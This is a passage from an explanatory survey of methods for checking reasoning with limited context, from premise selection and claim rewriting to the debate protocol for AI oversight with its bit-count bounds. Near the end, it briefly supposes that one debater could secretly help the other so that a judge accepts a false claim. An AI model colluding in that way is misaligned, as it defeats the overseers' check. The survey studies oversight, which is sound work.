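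The weakest-link rule can also be too lenient, because it ignores how doubts about separate steps accumulate. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) compares two ways to score an argument. The weakest-link method gives it the lowest weight of any premise or inference in it, while the simple product method multiplies all the weights. An argument with four steps, each 70 per cent likely to hold, scores 0.70 by the first method and 0.24 by the second, which is the chance that all four hold if the steps are independent. Ought's rule would still accept this argument at a threshold of 50 per cent.

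Later work with language models tested the idea that one objection should be enough to reject an argument. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model check a mathematical proof several times and rejected the proof if any check reported an error. In the version that worked best, the model checked the whole proof, then concentrated on each half, then on each quarter, for up to seven checks. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini caught 81.6 per cent of the flawed proofs with this method, compared with about 66 per cent with a single check, but the share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 91.7 to 85.0 per cent. Majority voting on repeated checks of the whole proof made almost no difference, because a flawed proof is still accepted when most checks miss the error.

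The harm a single veto can do depends on how often the checker raises a false alarm. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected although human graders had marked them correct. Ten contained critical errors that the graders had missed, and only four of the objections were nonsense. For the smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. These checks combined repeated reading with closer attention to parts of a proof, so the results support using a veto but do not measure the effect of withholding context.

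### Ought's remedies and later tests

Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals as claims in their own words, so that they could point out that evidence was missing. These rebuttals could have supporting quotations and rebuttals of their own. Ought also proposed smaller steps, which would make gaps easier to notice, and deeper trees, which could carry more indirect evidence. Judges would get better instructions and more practice, including with figurative language, and other people would review the root claims and trees before judging began. Ought also suggested starting with an easier subject, such as arguments about arithmetic.

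Some of these remedies conflict with each other. Smaller steps and deeper trees both add steps, so under the weakest-link rule they would help only if each step became reliable enough to offset the increase.

Ought had not tried any of these changes when it published the results, and it did not try them later in this programme. It had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and moved on to Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool. In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the researcher Wei Dai later said the results were not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups. The post shows no reply. When asked elsewhere whether anyone was still working on factored cognition, Stuhlmüller said that Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI were interested in it. He also pointed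 to Selection-Inference, a machine-learning method that favours reasoning steps which each make sense on their own.

Later experiments with language models tested whether deeper arguments lead to better verdicts, but did not hide a source text from the judge. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. At depth 2, it does the same for each of those arguments. The model then scores every argument separately, with a prompt that contains only the argument and the statement it supports or attacks. A formula combines the scores, so a weak argument has little effect on the result instead of defeating the claim. For example, a claim that starts at 50 per cent ends at 70 per cent if the supporting argument scores 80 per cent and the attacking one scores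 40 per cent.

The effect of the second layer of arguments depended on the claim's starting score. Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, when every claim started at 50 per cent, two layers were more accurate than one in 15 cases and less accurate in five. When claims started at the model's own estimate, two layers were more accurate in only four cases and less accurate in 12. No difference exceeded four percentage points. On medical claims, the larger model GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time when asked directly. Starting from its own estimate, it was right 83 per cent of the time with one layer and 80 per cent with two.

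A second layer made almost no difference in a newer test either. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) had models predict the outcomes of debates, court cases and similar discussions. Their method reached 78.32 per cent accuracy at depth 1 and 78.41 per cent at depth 2, compared with 74.38 per cent when a model answered directly. On the same material, the system from Freedman and colleagues scored 65.69 and 64.64 per cent, both below the direct answer. In the new method, the model had the full discussion when it wrote the arguments, so we can infer little from the result about judges who see only fragments.

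Han and colleagues also compared ways of combining the same arguments at depth 2. Their formula did better than a model that read all the arguments together. That model scored 73.92 per cent, or 75.07 per cent when it also received the scores and the links between arguments. A fixed rule for combining separate judgments can therefore do better than one model that reads everything, at least when the rule weighs the arguments instead of relying on only one.

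The proposal to let experts rebut in their own words resembles the format of later debate experiments. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes some in which the judge cannot read the story being debated, but the debaters can argue freely and support their points with certified quotations from it. A debater can explain that a quotation is ironic or that evidence is missing, but the judge still has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

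## Preparing a step or claim to be checked alone

In Ought's trees, an expert who had read the whole review chose the few quotations that each judge saw, and many verdicts were wrong because of what those quotations left out. Researchers who use language models as checkers have since looked for more systematic ways to decide what a checker needs. They can give the checker a reasoning step together with the earlier steps it depends on. If a claim comes from a longer text, they can add the missing details to the claim so that it makes sense without the text.

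### Finding the premises of a step

Suppose a theatre has 20 rows of 15 seats and has sold 240 tickets at £8 each. A model works out the takings and the number of empty seats:

1. The theatre has 20 × 15 = 350 seats.
2. The tickets brought in 240 × £8 = £1,920.
3. 350 − 240 = 110 seats are empty.

Someone checking step 3 needs the question and step 1, but not step 2. The subtraction is right and step 3 follows from step 1, but its conclusion is wrong because the theatre has 300 seats and 60 are empty.

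*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that lets a checker verify it. Premises resemble a certificate, but they establish only that the step follows from them. Step 1 is enough to show that step 3 follows from it, but not that 110 seats are really empty.

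Their method has three stages. A model first lists the premises of each step in the solution. It then checks each step alone for calculation mistakes, and together with its premises for logical errors. Finally, a program follows the links between premises and the steps that use them. If a step has passed its own checks but depends on a faulty premise, the program marks it as an "accumulation error". In the theatre example, the model should reject step 1 and accept steps 2 and 3, and the program should then mark step 3 as an accumulation error because it inherits the error in step 1.

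### Gains and losses on mathematics problems

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on solutions by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to problems from four collections, including GSM8K (word problems for schoolchildren) and MATH (competition problems). From each collection they took 50 solutions with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong one. They also had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions to create more flawed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers inspected 71 examples and found problems with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

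For comparison, a checker saw the question and all earlier steps and classified the current step in a single response. The table shows how often GPT-4o classified steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with a wrong final answer.

| Type of step | With all earlier steps (%) | With premises GPT-4o selected (%) | With premises from the reference labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8 | 94.2 | 96.8 |
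| Contains its own error | 48.2 | 55.1 | 60.0 |
| Inherits an error | 13.2 | 44.9 | 41.8 |
| All steps | 53.8 | 65.2 | 67.0 |

The biggest improvement was on inherited errors, but that comparison is uneven because a checker with the full solution had to recognise these errors itself, whereas in the new method a program finds them by following the links. The rise from 48 to 55 per cent on steps with their own errors is better evidence that a checker can do better with less context, though some of that gain may come from asking the model two narrow questions instead of one broad one.

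Checkers were also stricter when they saw less. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, models tend to call a step correct, and this bias weakens when they see only the premises. That helps with wrong solutions but can hurt with correct ones. On MATH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.9 to 70.1 per cent on wrong solutions and fell from 98.6 to 91.8 per cent on correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B gained about five points on wrong MATH solutions but dropped from 90.6 to 51.0 per cent on correct ones, so its overall MATH accuracy fell from 60.2 to 54.9 per cent.

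Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. Given selected premises, GPT-4o correctly classified 86.7 per cent of steps in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but 65.2 per cent in those with natural errors. Tests that rely on planted errors can therefore overstate a checker's accuracy.

### The wide reading moves to another worker

The checker in this method can read very little only because another worker first selects the premises of each step. To select them, that worker reads the question and the whole solution up to that step. In a solution with 100 steps, it reads 4,950 earlier steps in total, counting repeats. If each step has two premises, the checkers read about 200 earlier steps in total, also counting repeats.

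The checker also needs the selection to be complete. Without step 1, someone checking step 3 of the theatre problem can't tell where the number 350 came from, and must either reject a valid step or take the number on trust. An unnecessary premise only adds a little reading. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore care most about recall, the share of the real premises that the model finds. GPT-4o's recall was 94.4 per cent on GSM8K and 89.8 per cent on MATH, while that of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was 63.5 and 59.7 per cent.

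Even a model with high recall will probably miss some premises in a long solution. If it finds each premise 94.4 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and each of ten steps has two premises, it finds all 20 only about 32 per cent of the time. Missing premises did limited harm in these experiments. Replacing GPT-4o's own selections with the reference premises changed its average accuracy by at most 3.5 points on any of the four collections, and on GSM8K it was slightly more accurate with its own selections. Steps in school mathematics often repeat the numbers they use, so a missing premise may matter less.

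Asking about two steps at a time could avoid the wide reading. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this too, having the model decide for each pair whether the earlier step was a premise of the later one. On correct GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's recall rose from 93.7 to 99.0 per cent, but the share of selected steps that were real premises fell from 89.4 to 75.3 per cent, often because it selected steps that mattered only through another step. GPT-4o mini did much worse, with recall falling from 86.7 to 54.0 per cent on solutions with planted errors. The number of questions also grows with the square of the number of steps.

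Another option is to make the producer state the premises. Ling and colleagues (2023), whose work Mukherjee and colleagues name as the closest forerunner of their own, had the model write its solutions in a format called a natural program, which declares what each step relies on. This format does not work for solutions that already exist in ordinary prose. *LogicTrack* (2026) also has the producer list the given facts and earlier verified conclusions that each new step uses, along with any unstated background knowledge, such as that a father is a parent. Another model translates the step into formal logic, and the system checks it while the reasoning is still under way.

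A list of premises can include bad ones. *VeriCoT* (2025) gives the example of a chain of reasoning that holds only if the sky is purple. A checker that takes the premises for granted would accept it. In VeriCoT, a judge model therefore compares each premise attributed to a document with the document itself, so this stage again requires wide reading.

Modern reasoning models produce much longer chains than the ones in these experiments. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped the links between steps in 1,260 of these longer chains. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model QwQ-32B wrote about 456 steps on average, most a sentence or less. Yet across models and subjects, each step had on average only 1.3 to 2.0 links to earlier steps. A checker may therefore need little context even when the chain is very long.

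However, the links are hard for models to find. Human annotators agreed closely on the links' locations and types, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When Lee and colleagues compared five models with the human annotations, the best reached 0.68. Finding them was harder than selecting premises because there were 14 types of link to tell apart.

The same links show which errors affect the answer. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6 per cent of the wrong steps in reasoning models' chains did not feed into a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0 per cent fed into an answer that was still right, and 14.4 per cent led to a wrong one. A checker that applied Ought's rule of rejecting an argument for one bad step to every step in such a chain would therefore reject many correct answers.

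### Newer models and wider context

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Graph of Verification* that the right amount of context depends on how the producer has written the solution. They started with number triangles, which begin with a row of four-digit numbers. Each new row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the previous row, until one number remains. A triangle with eight starting numbers has 28 sums. The checker saw only one sum at a time.

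A checker's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions it accepted and the share of faulty ones in which it found the first error. On triangles with eight starting numbers, Qwen2.5-72B scored 98.1 when it checked sums separately and 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once. This task is about as favourable as possible to checking with little context, because each sum contains everything needed to check it. The planted errors were also all wrong digits in the results. If the producer had copied a number wrongly from the row above, a checker that saw only the sum could not have noticed.

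For solutions in ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues gave the checker one paragraph at a time, along with all the earlier paragraphs that had passed. With Qwen2.5-72B, this method scored 80.3 on GSM8K problems, compared with 74.1 for premise selection and 75.6 for checking the whole solution at once. On MATH problems, the scores were 75.2, 66.5 and 60.7, in the same order. The researchers say premise selection did worse because it is fragile in loosely written text. But their method also checks whole paragraphs, while premise selection checks single steps, so the extra context may not explain the whole difference.

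*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same approaches on 400 GSM8K solutions and 450 chains of medical reasoning, using several models, including the newer DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Method, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | GSM8K: sound solutions accepted (%) | GSM8K: first errors found (%) | Medical: sound chains accepted (%) | Medical: first errors found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
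| Whole solution at once | 79.3 | 80.7 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
| Step with selected premises | 82.9 | 77.8 | 68.4 | 23.6 |
| Paragraph with all earlier paragraphs | 95.3 | 79.7 | 59.1 | 33.8 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 95.3 | 80.7 | 48.9 | 42.2 |

Premise selection did not help this model find errors on GSM8K, although it had raised the share of first errors found by the older Qwen2.5-32B from 45.9 to 58.0 per cent. On medical reasoning, premise selection made DeepSeek-V3.2 far more lenient, so that it accepted about twice as many sound chains but found only about half as many errors.

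Results for premise selection also vary between studies. With Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K, Fang and colleagues report that the method accepted 97.8 per cent of sound solutions and found 59.7 per cent of first errors, whereas Wang and colleagues report 75.1 and 68.6 per cent. Implementation apparently matters as much as the choice of method.

Premises are always earlier steps, but the context that reveals an error sometimes comes later. Wang and colleagues point out that a medical statement can look plausible by itself even though an earlier decision has already led the reasoning towards the wrong diagnosis. Their method therefore checks two things about each step: whether it follows from what came before, and whether the next step can safely build on it. If the first is true but the second is not, a model breaks that stretch of reasoning into smaller steps and checks it again. It then compares several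 candidates for the original error, partly by rewriting each one to see whether the conflict disappears.

They also prove that checking each step only against the earlier ones is not always enough. Two chains can receive identical verdicts on whether each step follows from the earlier ones, yet differ in where a step first conflicts with the next one, so no rule based only on those verdicts can distinguish them. In a test with Qwen2.5-32B, removing the forward-looking question lowered the share of first errors found from 68.1 to 58.9 per cent.

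Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, used premise selection with GPT-5 on 13 long chains containing 1,171 checkable sentences. Their system also looked up factual statements on the web and used a logic solver to test whether each step followed from its premises. It found more of the errors than a simple prompt to GPT-5 did (80 per cent against 66 per cent), but a smaller share of the sentences it flagged were wrong (31 per cent against 43 per cent). Some of these false alarms occur because the solver rejects a step that relies on any unstated assumption, even one that a human reader would fill in without noticing. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a person reviews the flagged sentences.

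### Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone

Many fact-checking systems split a long answer into short claims, then look for evidence for each one. A checker can't verify a claim such as "she won a medal in 1986" without knowing who "she" is. The usual remedy is to add the missing details to the claim so that it is self-contained.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, show that one can add too little or too much context to a claim. Their example is an answer about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Her name alone is not enough, because a checker might accept evidence about another Ann Jansson. Adding "the Swedish footballer" solves this. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF makes the claim harder to confirm, because a source that mentions a medal may not give her date of birth. They recommend the version that still identifies the right person or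 event and is fully supported by the most documents.

An unnecessary detail in a claim is one more thing to prove, while an unnecessary premise only gives the checker a little more to read. To measure the effect of added details, Gunjal and Durrett had a model write articles that supported everything in an answer except one detail. One claim, for instance, became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", and the article was supposed to leave out that the album was a compilation. Added details turned 13.4 per cent of all claims from supported to unsupported with a simple rewriting prompt, and 3.9 per cent with a stricter one. Gunjal and Durrett read these cases and judged the added detail unnecessary in 73 per cent of them for the simple prompt and 44 per cent for the stricter one, and necessary in the rest.

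It is less obvious how to tell whether a claim contains enough information. *TriQua* (2026) has a judge model read the claim alone and look for expressions that refer to something outside it, such as "other conferences". A claim with such an expression fails if the source makes clear what the expression refers to, because the claim should have included that information, and passes if the source is equally vague.

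*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes a different test, in which missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. Its example is the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which Smith's support for regulation clashed with the host's free-market views. A checker who searches the web might find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and reject the claim, although the original sentence is accurate. Mentioning the podcast could therefore change the verdict, but a checker who sees only the claim can't tell that this context is missing.

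Conversely, a claim can omit a name and still be clear. Only one court fits the claim that "the court" helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. A test of wording could well reject this harmless claim and accept the misleading one about John Smith.

To apply their test, Metropolitansky and Larson have a model write a full version of each claim that includes all the relevant context. The system searches for evidence for the original claim and the full version separately, and a judge model decides whether each has support. If the original has support, the judge also decides whether the evidence found for it supports the full version. They compared four ways of extracting claims, including their own method, Claimify, on answers from Microsoft Copilot. The table shows the results with Google Search.

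| Method | Acceptable result (%) | Original passes, full version fails (%) | Original fails, full version passes (%) | Both pass, but the original's evidence does not support the full version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 80.6 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| DnD | 78.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| VeriScore | 78.3 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| SAFE | 78.2 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.2 |

The last column covers claims that pass for the wrong reason. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" might pass because a John Miller designs buildings, when the original sentence called Stephen Miller, Donald Trump's adviser, the architect of Trump's immigration policies. Without this column, the methods are very close. Adding context changed the verdict for 11.5 per cent of Claimify's claims and 11.9 to 13.0 per cent of the other methods' claims, or roughly one claim in eight. Some of these changes may be due to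 chance, because the system searches for evidence separately for the claim with and without context.

The test measures whether the two verdicts agree, so a result also passes when both are wrong in the same way. The full version draws only on the user's question and the five preceding sentences, so the comparison leaves out more distant context. Someone has to read the question and those sentences to write the full version, so a checker who receives only the short claim cannot run the test.

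Sometimes a sentence is ambiguous even in context. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both areas, or that each benefited in one. If the surrounding text does not make clear which is meant, Claimify produces no claim from the sentence. When Claimify adds information that a sentence only implies, it can put that information in square brackets so the checker knows which words are an interpretation.

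### Short passages first, then the whole source

A claim can be self-contained and still need evidence from several places. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking whether a model's answer agrees with the documents it was given. The system splits the answer into claims and compares each claim first with short, overlapping passages and then with the full source.

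In their example, the source is a policy with four sentences:

1. The promotional extension is available only on the free-trial plan.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

A model's answer about the free trial contains five claims. The system checks them against three two-sentence passages. A result of "not found" means the passage neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

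| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Full source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Not found | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend the free trial once, by seven days | Not found | Not found | Not found | Supported |
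| The trial includes priority email support | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The claim about the extension is true, but no single passage is enough to show it. Sentence 1 identifies the qualifying plan, sentence 2 identifies the qualifying users, and sentence 4 gives the length of the extension. These three sentences would make a good certificate, but someone has to read beyond a single passage to know that they belong together. Checking the claim about email support against each passage separately gives the same results, because the policy contains nothing about email support, so only a checker who reads the full source can tell the two claims apart.

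The passage checks only give hints to the judge model, which reads the full source. If a passage seems to support or contradict a claim, the system tells the judge where to look, but the judge must find the evidence again. It may reach a different verdict because the surrounding text might resolve an apparent contradiction or override apparent support. If no passage contains relevant text, the judge searches the full source without a hint.

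Yu and colleagues measured what each stage contributes on 408 answers from the RAGTruth++ dataset, with GPT-4o mini as the checker. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an unsupported or contradicted statement, and recall is the share of answers with such a statement that the system flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
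| One prompt with the full answer and source | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| Separate claims, checked against passages | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| The same, then checked against the full source | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from splitting the answer into claims and checking them against passages. Their results for locating the faulty words fit this conclusion, with the complete system scoring an F1 of 0.404 and the single prompt 0.081. For deciding whether an answer contains a fault, though, more of the gain seems to come from reading the full source. Splitting the work raised F1 by 0.013, and reading the full source afterwards raised it by a further 0.036.

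On a larger set of 2,675 answers, reading the full source left F1 unchanged at 0.845, raising recall from 0.881 to 0.920 but lowering precision from 0.811 to 0.781. The clearest benefit was in detecting claims that the source does not mention, where F1 rose by 0.205. This is as one would expect, because no short excerpt can prove that the full source omits a claim.

Passage length also mattered. The standard passages were 25 sentences long, and neighbouring passages overlapped by ten sentences. When Yu and colleagues shortened the passages to 15 sentences and kept the overlap, precision fell from 0.772 to 0.636, while recall fell only from 0.921 to 0.895. The shorter passages therefore mainly caused false alarms about sound answers, even though the judge still read the full source afterwards. Lengthening the passages to 35 sentences brought no improvement over 25.

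A checker with all the evidence can still get the verdict wrong. Yu and colleagues report that their system sometimes treats a tentative statement in the source as support for a definite one in the answer. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a fact-checking system that misjudged 78 of 293 claims. The paper reports 56 wrong verdicts in cases where the checker had complete evidence. In five cases, the checker's verdict contradicted its own reasoning.

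## Debate, where an opponent chooses the step to check

Premise selection lets a checker read little, but only because another worker reads the whole solution and picks out what the checker needs. In debate, an opponent who wants to find a flaw does that reading. Two AI systems that have both seen all the material argue against each other, and the judge reads only their statements and the small piece of material they end up disagreeing about.

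In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither system has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting, not as a general truth.

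### One path through the argument

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss beaches or flight prices, which a full argument would cover. Each reply must answer the one before it, and if Alice switched to Hawaii she would lose, because she would be admitting that Bali is better than Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. The judge can treat the outcome as evidence about the whole tree if both debaters chose the best moves available.

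The book with 100 chapters of 100 pages shows how checking one path can be enough. Alice claims that every chapter has a page containing statement X, and Bob disputes this. Bob names a chapter, Alice names a page in it, and the judge reads only that page. If the claim is true, Alice can win by finding a page with X in whichever chapter Bob names. If it is false, Bob can win by naming a chapter without X, because no page Alice picks from it will contain the statement.

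A certificate that all 100 chapters contain X would take 100 pages, one from each chapter. The judge reads only one page, which leaves open whether the other 99 chapters contain X. That page settles the question only because Bob has read the book, wants to win, and would have named a chapter without X if there were one. If Bob picked a chapter at random, he would miss a single chapter without X 99 times in 100, and the judge would notice nothing unusual. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, similarly said in an interview with Filan (2021) that a debater's victory is evidence for an answer only if the opponent was really raising the relevant criticisms.

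Debate also makes some claims with very long certificates easy to check. To confirm that none of a document's 1,000 pages contains X, a checker working alone must read them all. In a debate, Bob names a page that he says contains X, and the judge reads only that page. The judge also needs to read only one page to check Alice's claim that the total number of pages containing X is even. Alice states whether the number is odd or even in each half of the document, and the judge checks that her answers fit her claim about the total. If they fit but the claim is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single page, which the judge reads.

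Irving and colleagues use halving to count prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500, with 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,962 above. Bob knows the upper half contains only 36,960, so he challenges that figure, and Alice has to divide that half again. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge does some addition and tests that number.

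Sometimes the threat of a check is enough to discourage lying. In an informal game, people debated in ordinary language about photographs of cats and dogs, but each could reveal only one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing it, so leaving it hidden in effect admits that she told the truth. Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, although they did not test this formally.

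Under Ought's rule that every step must pass, judges' mistakes add up, so a long sound argument almost always fails. In a debate the judge rules on only one step, so with the same error rates as before, a true claim passes 90 per cent of the time and a false one 30 per cent, however long the argument. If five people judge that step and the majority decides, those rates become about 99 and 16 per cent.

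This comparison makes debate look better than it is, because it assumes that all sound steps are equally easy to judge. A dishonest opponent will pick the step the judge is most likely to misjudge. If 49 steps are obvious and one looks suspicious to a layperson, the opponent will challenge that one.

### How many bits the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's reading by debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the input and the debate together, for the side with the right answer to be able to win every time. It doesn't count how much the debaters write. In the book example, the judge reads seven bits to learn which of 100 chapters Bob names, seven to learn which of 100 pages Alice names, and one to check whether that page contains X, for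 a total of 15.

A more general protocol works for any computation built from gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice, who claims that the final answer is 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that gate.

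The table shows a three-gate circuit with inputs a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 1, and two ways Alice could reach the false answer 0.

| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Alice lies at G1 | Alice lies at G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | a AND b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G2 | c OR d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G3 (the answer) | G1 AND G2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice lies at G1, the value of G3 is also wrong, but it follows from what she wrote, like the inherited error in the theatre problem. Bob therefore has to point to G1, where the judge finds a 0 although two 1s should give a 1. If she lies at G3, he points there. When the answer is false, at least one gate has a value that doesn't follow from its inputs, because otherwise every value would be correct, including the answer. If Alice is honest, there is no faulty gate for Bob to point to.

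The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value that Alice gave for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. Picking out one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, and the other three values take one bit each, so

debate query complexity ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, the judge reads the 20-bit pointer and at most three of the more than one million bits Alice has to write, for a total of at most 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to the pointer.

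When every bit of the input can affect the answer, the judge also needs at least log₂ n reads for an input of n bits, which is ten for 1,000 pages and about 20 for a million. A judge who reads one bit at a time starts at a fixed position, then has two possible next positions, depending on that bit, then four, and so on. With nine reads, there are only 511 positions the judge could ever look at. In a document of 1,000 pages, some pages would then have no influence on the verdict, even when changing one of them changes the right answer. Choosing positions at random hardly helps, because a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 reads.

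Complexity theorists studied debates long before anyone applied them to AI safety. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits Chandra and Stockmeyer with showing in 1976 that debates before a judge with limited time can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, if the length of the debate grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

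Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge does not have to read all of such a debate. When it ends, Alice writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict. Bob points to a gate with an error, and the judge checks only that gate. The number of bits the judge reads grows only in proportion to log n. Judges who read this little can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, where "/poly" means that the judge may also use instructions prepared in advance for each length of input.

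For a million-bit input, the judge needs at least about 20 reads and can need more under the protocol, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are enough however complex the problem. If the judge's calculation has n² gates, the judge reads at most 43 bits, and with n³ gates at most 63, which is still very little of the input. It is also hard to prove that a problem needs more than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 reads, or about 26 for a million bits, would also show that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates. According to the paper, the best known minimum for an explicit problem was about 5n.

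In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that if a debate between two opponents has the right format, a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the debate, however large the problem. This is below log n for large problems, but it counts only the bits read from the debate, and the judge also has the complete input. For a city council with a 300-page bridge report, reading the input is most of the work.

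### What the count leaves out

All these proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which gate is wrong, or how many primes lie in any range that Alice chooses. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest debater in the original framework must be able to simulate exponentially many steps. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), it may also be unrealistic to assume that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. If Bob were secretly helping Alice, he could name a chapter that does contain X, and the judge would accept a false claim about the book.

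The count of 23 bits also leaves out the layout of the circuit, which specifies each gate's rule and the two values that feed it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that everyone knows the layout. Bob's pointer is a number, such as 700,000. To check that gate, the judge must know that it is, for example, an AND gate fed by gates 12 and 650,301. This one entry takes about 40 bits, nearly twice as many as the judge reads in the debate. The layout of the whole circuit takes more than 40 million bits, or about five megabytes.

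The judge can rely on a single entry only if the whole layout is trustworthy. Suppose the council wants to know whether the inspectors recommend permanently closing the bridge to lorries, but the circuit computes whether they recommend any restriction at all. Alice can fill in every gate correctly, so Bob will have no faulty gate to point to, and the judge will accept the answer to the wrong question. The council's purpose is verdict-changing context, but the 23 bits don't include it.

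Some layouts are so regular that they take almost no space to describe. For counting primes, the rule is to halve the range, whatever its size, and add the two counts. The layout of a computer program is also usually easy to agree on, because it comes from the program itself. *Verde* (2025) describes how to settle a dispute between two parties who ran the same neural-network training program and report different results. A referee finds the first training step where their records differ, then the first operation that differs within that step, and recomputes only that operation. This can take about a hundred times less computing and communication than re-running the whole step. The network's specification determines the order of the operations and the links between them, so the layout is not in dispute. Similar methods work for ordinary software, and *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013)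 reports a prototype for Windows programs, tested on cloud servers.

An argument in ordinary language has no such specification. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the debaters break up the claim as they go, so nobody needs the full layout in advance. But everyone has to agree at the start on a simple rule for combining the subclaims. The paper's example is a claim that a statistical assumption is justified, which the judge would believe if a majority of the correct published papers supported it. Someone can then judge one paper without opening the others. The debaters must still decide before they begin whether a majority of papers is a sensible test, and that question concerns the whole argument.

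Irving and colleagues saw a similar limit when one debater summarises many pieces of evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they were unsure whether it works in general. Other knowledge may have no useful steps to check. Barnes told Filan that debate is at best extremely inefficient for a claim such as "this rule of thumb worked on all the data I have seen", because it is unclear how to check the claim without going through the data again.

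### When a term changes its meaning between steps

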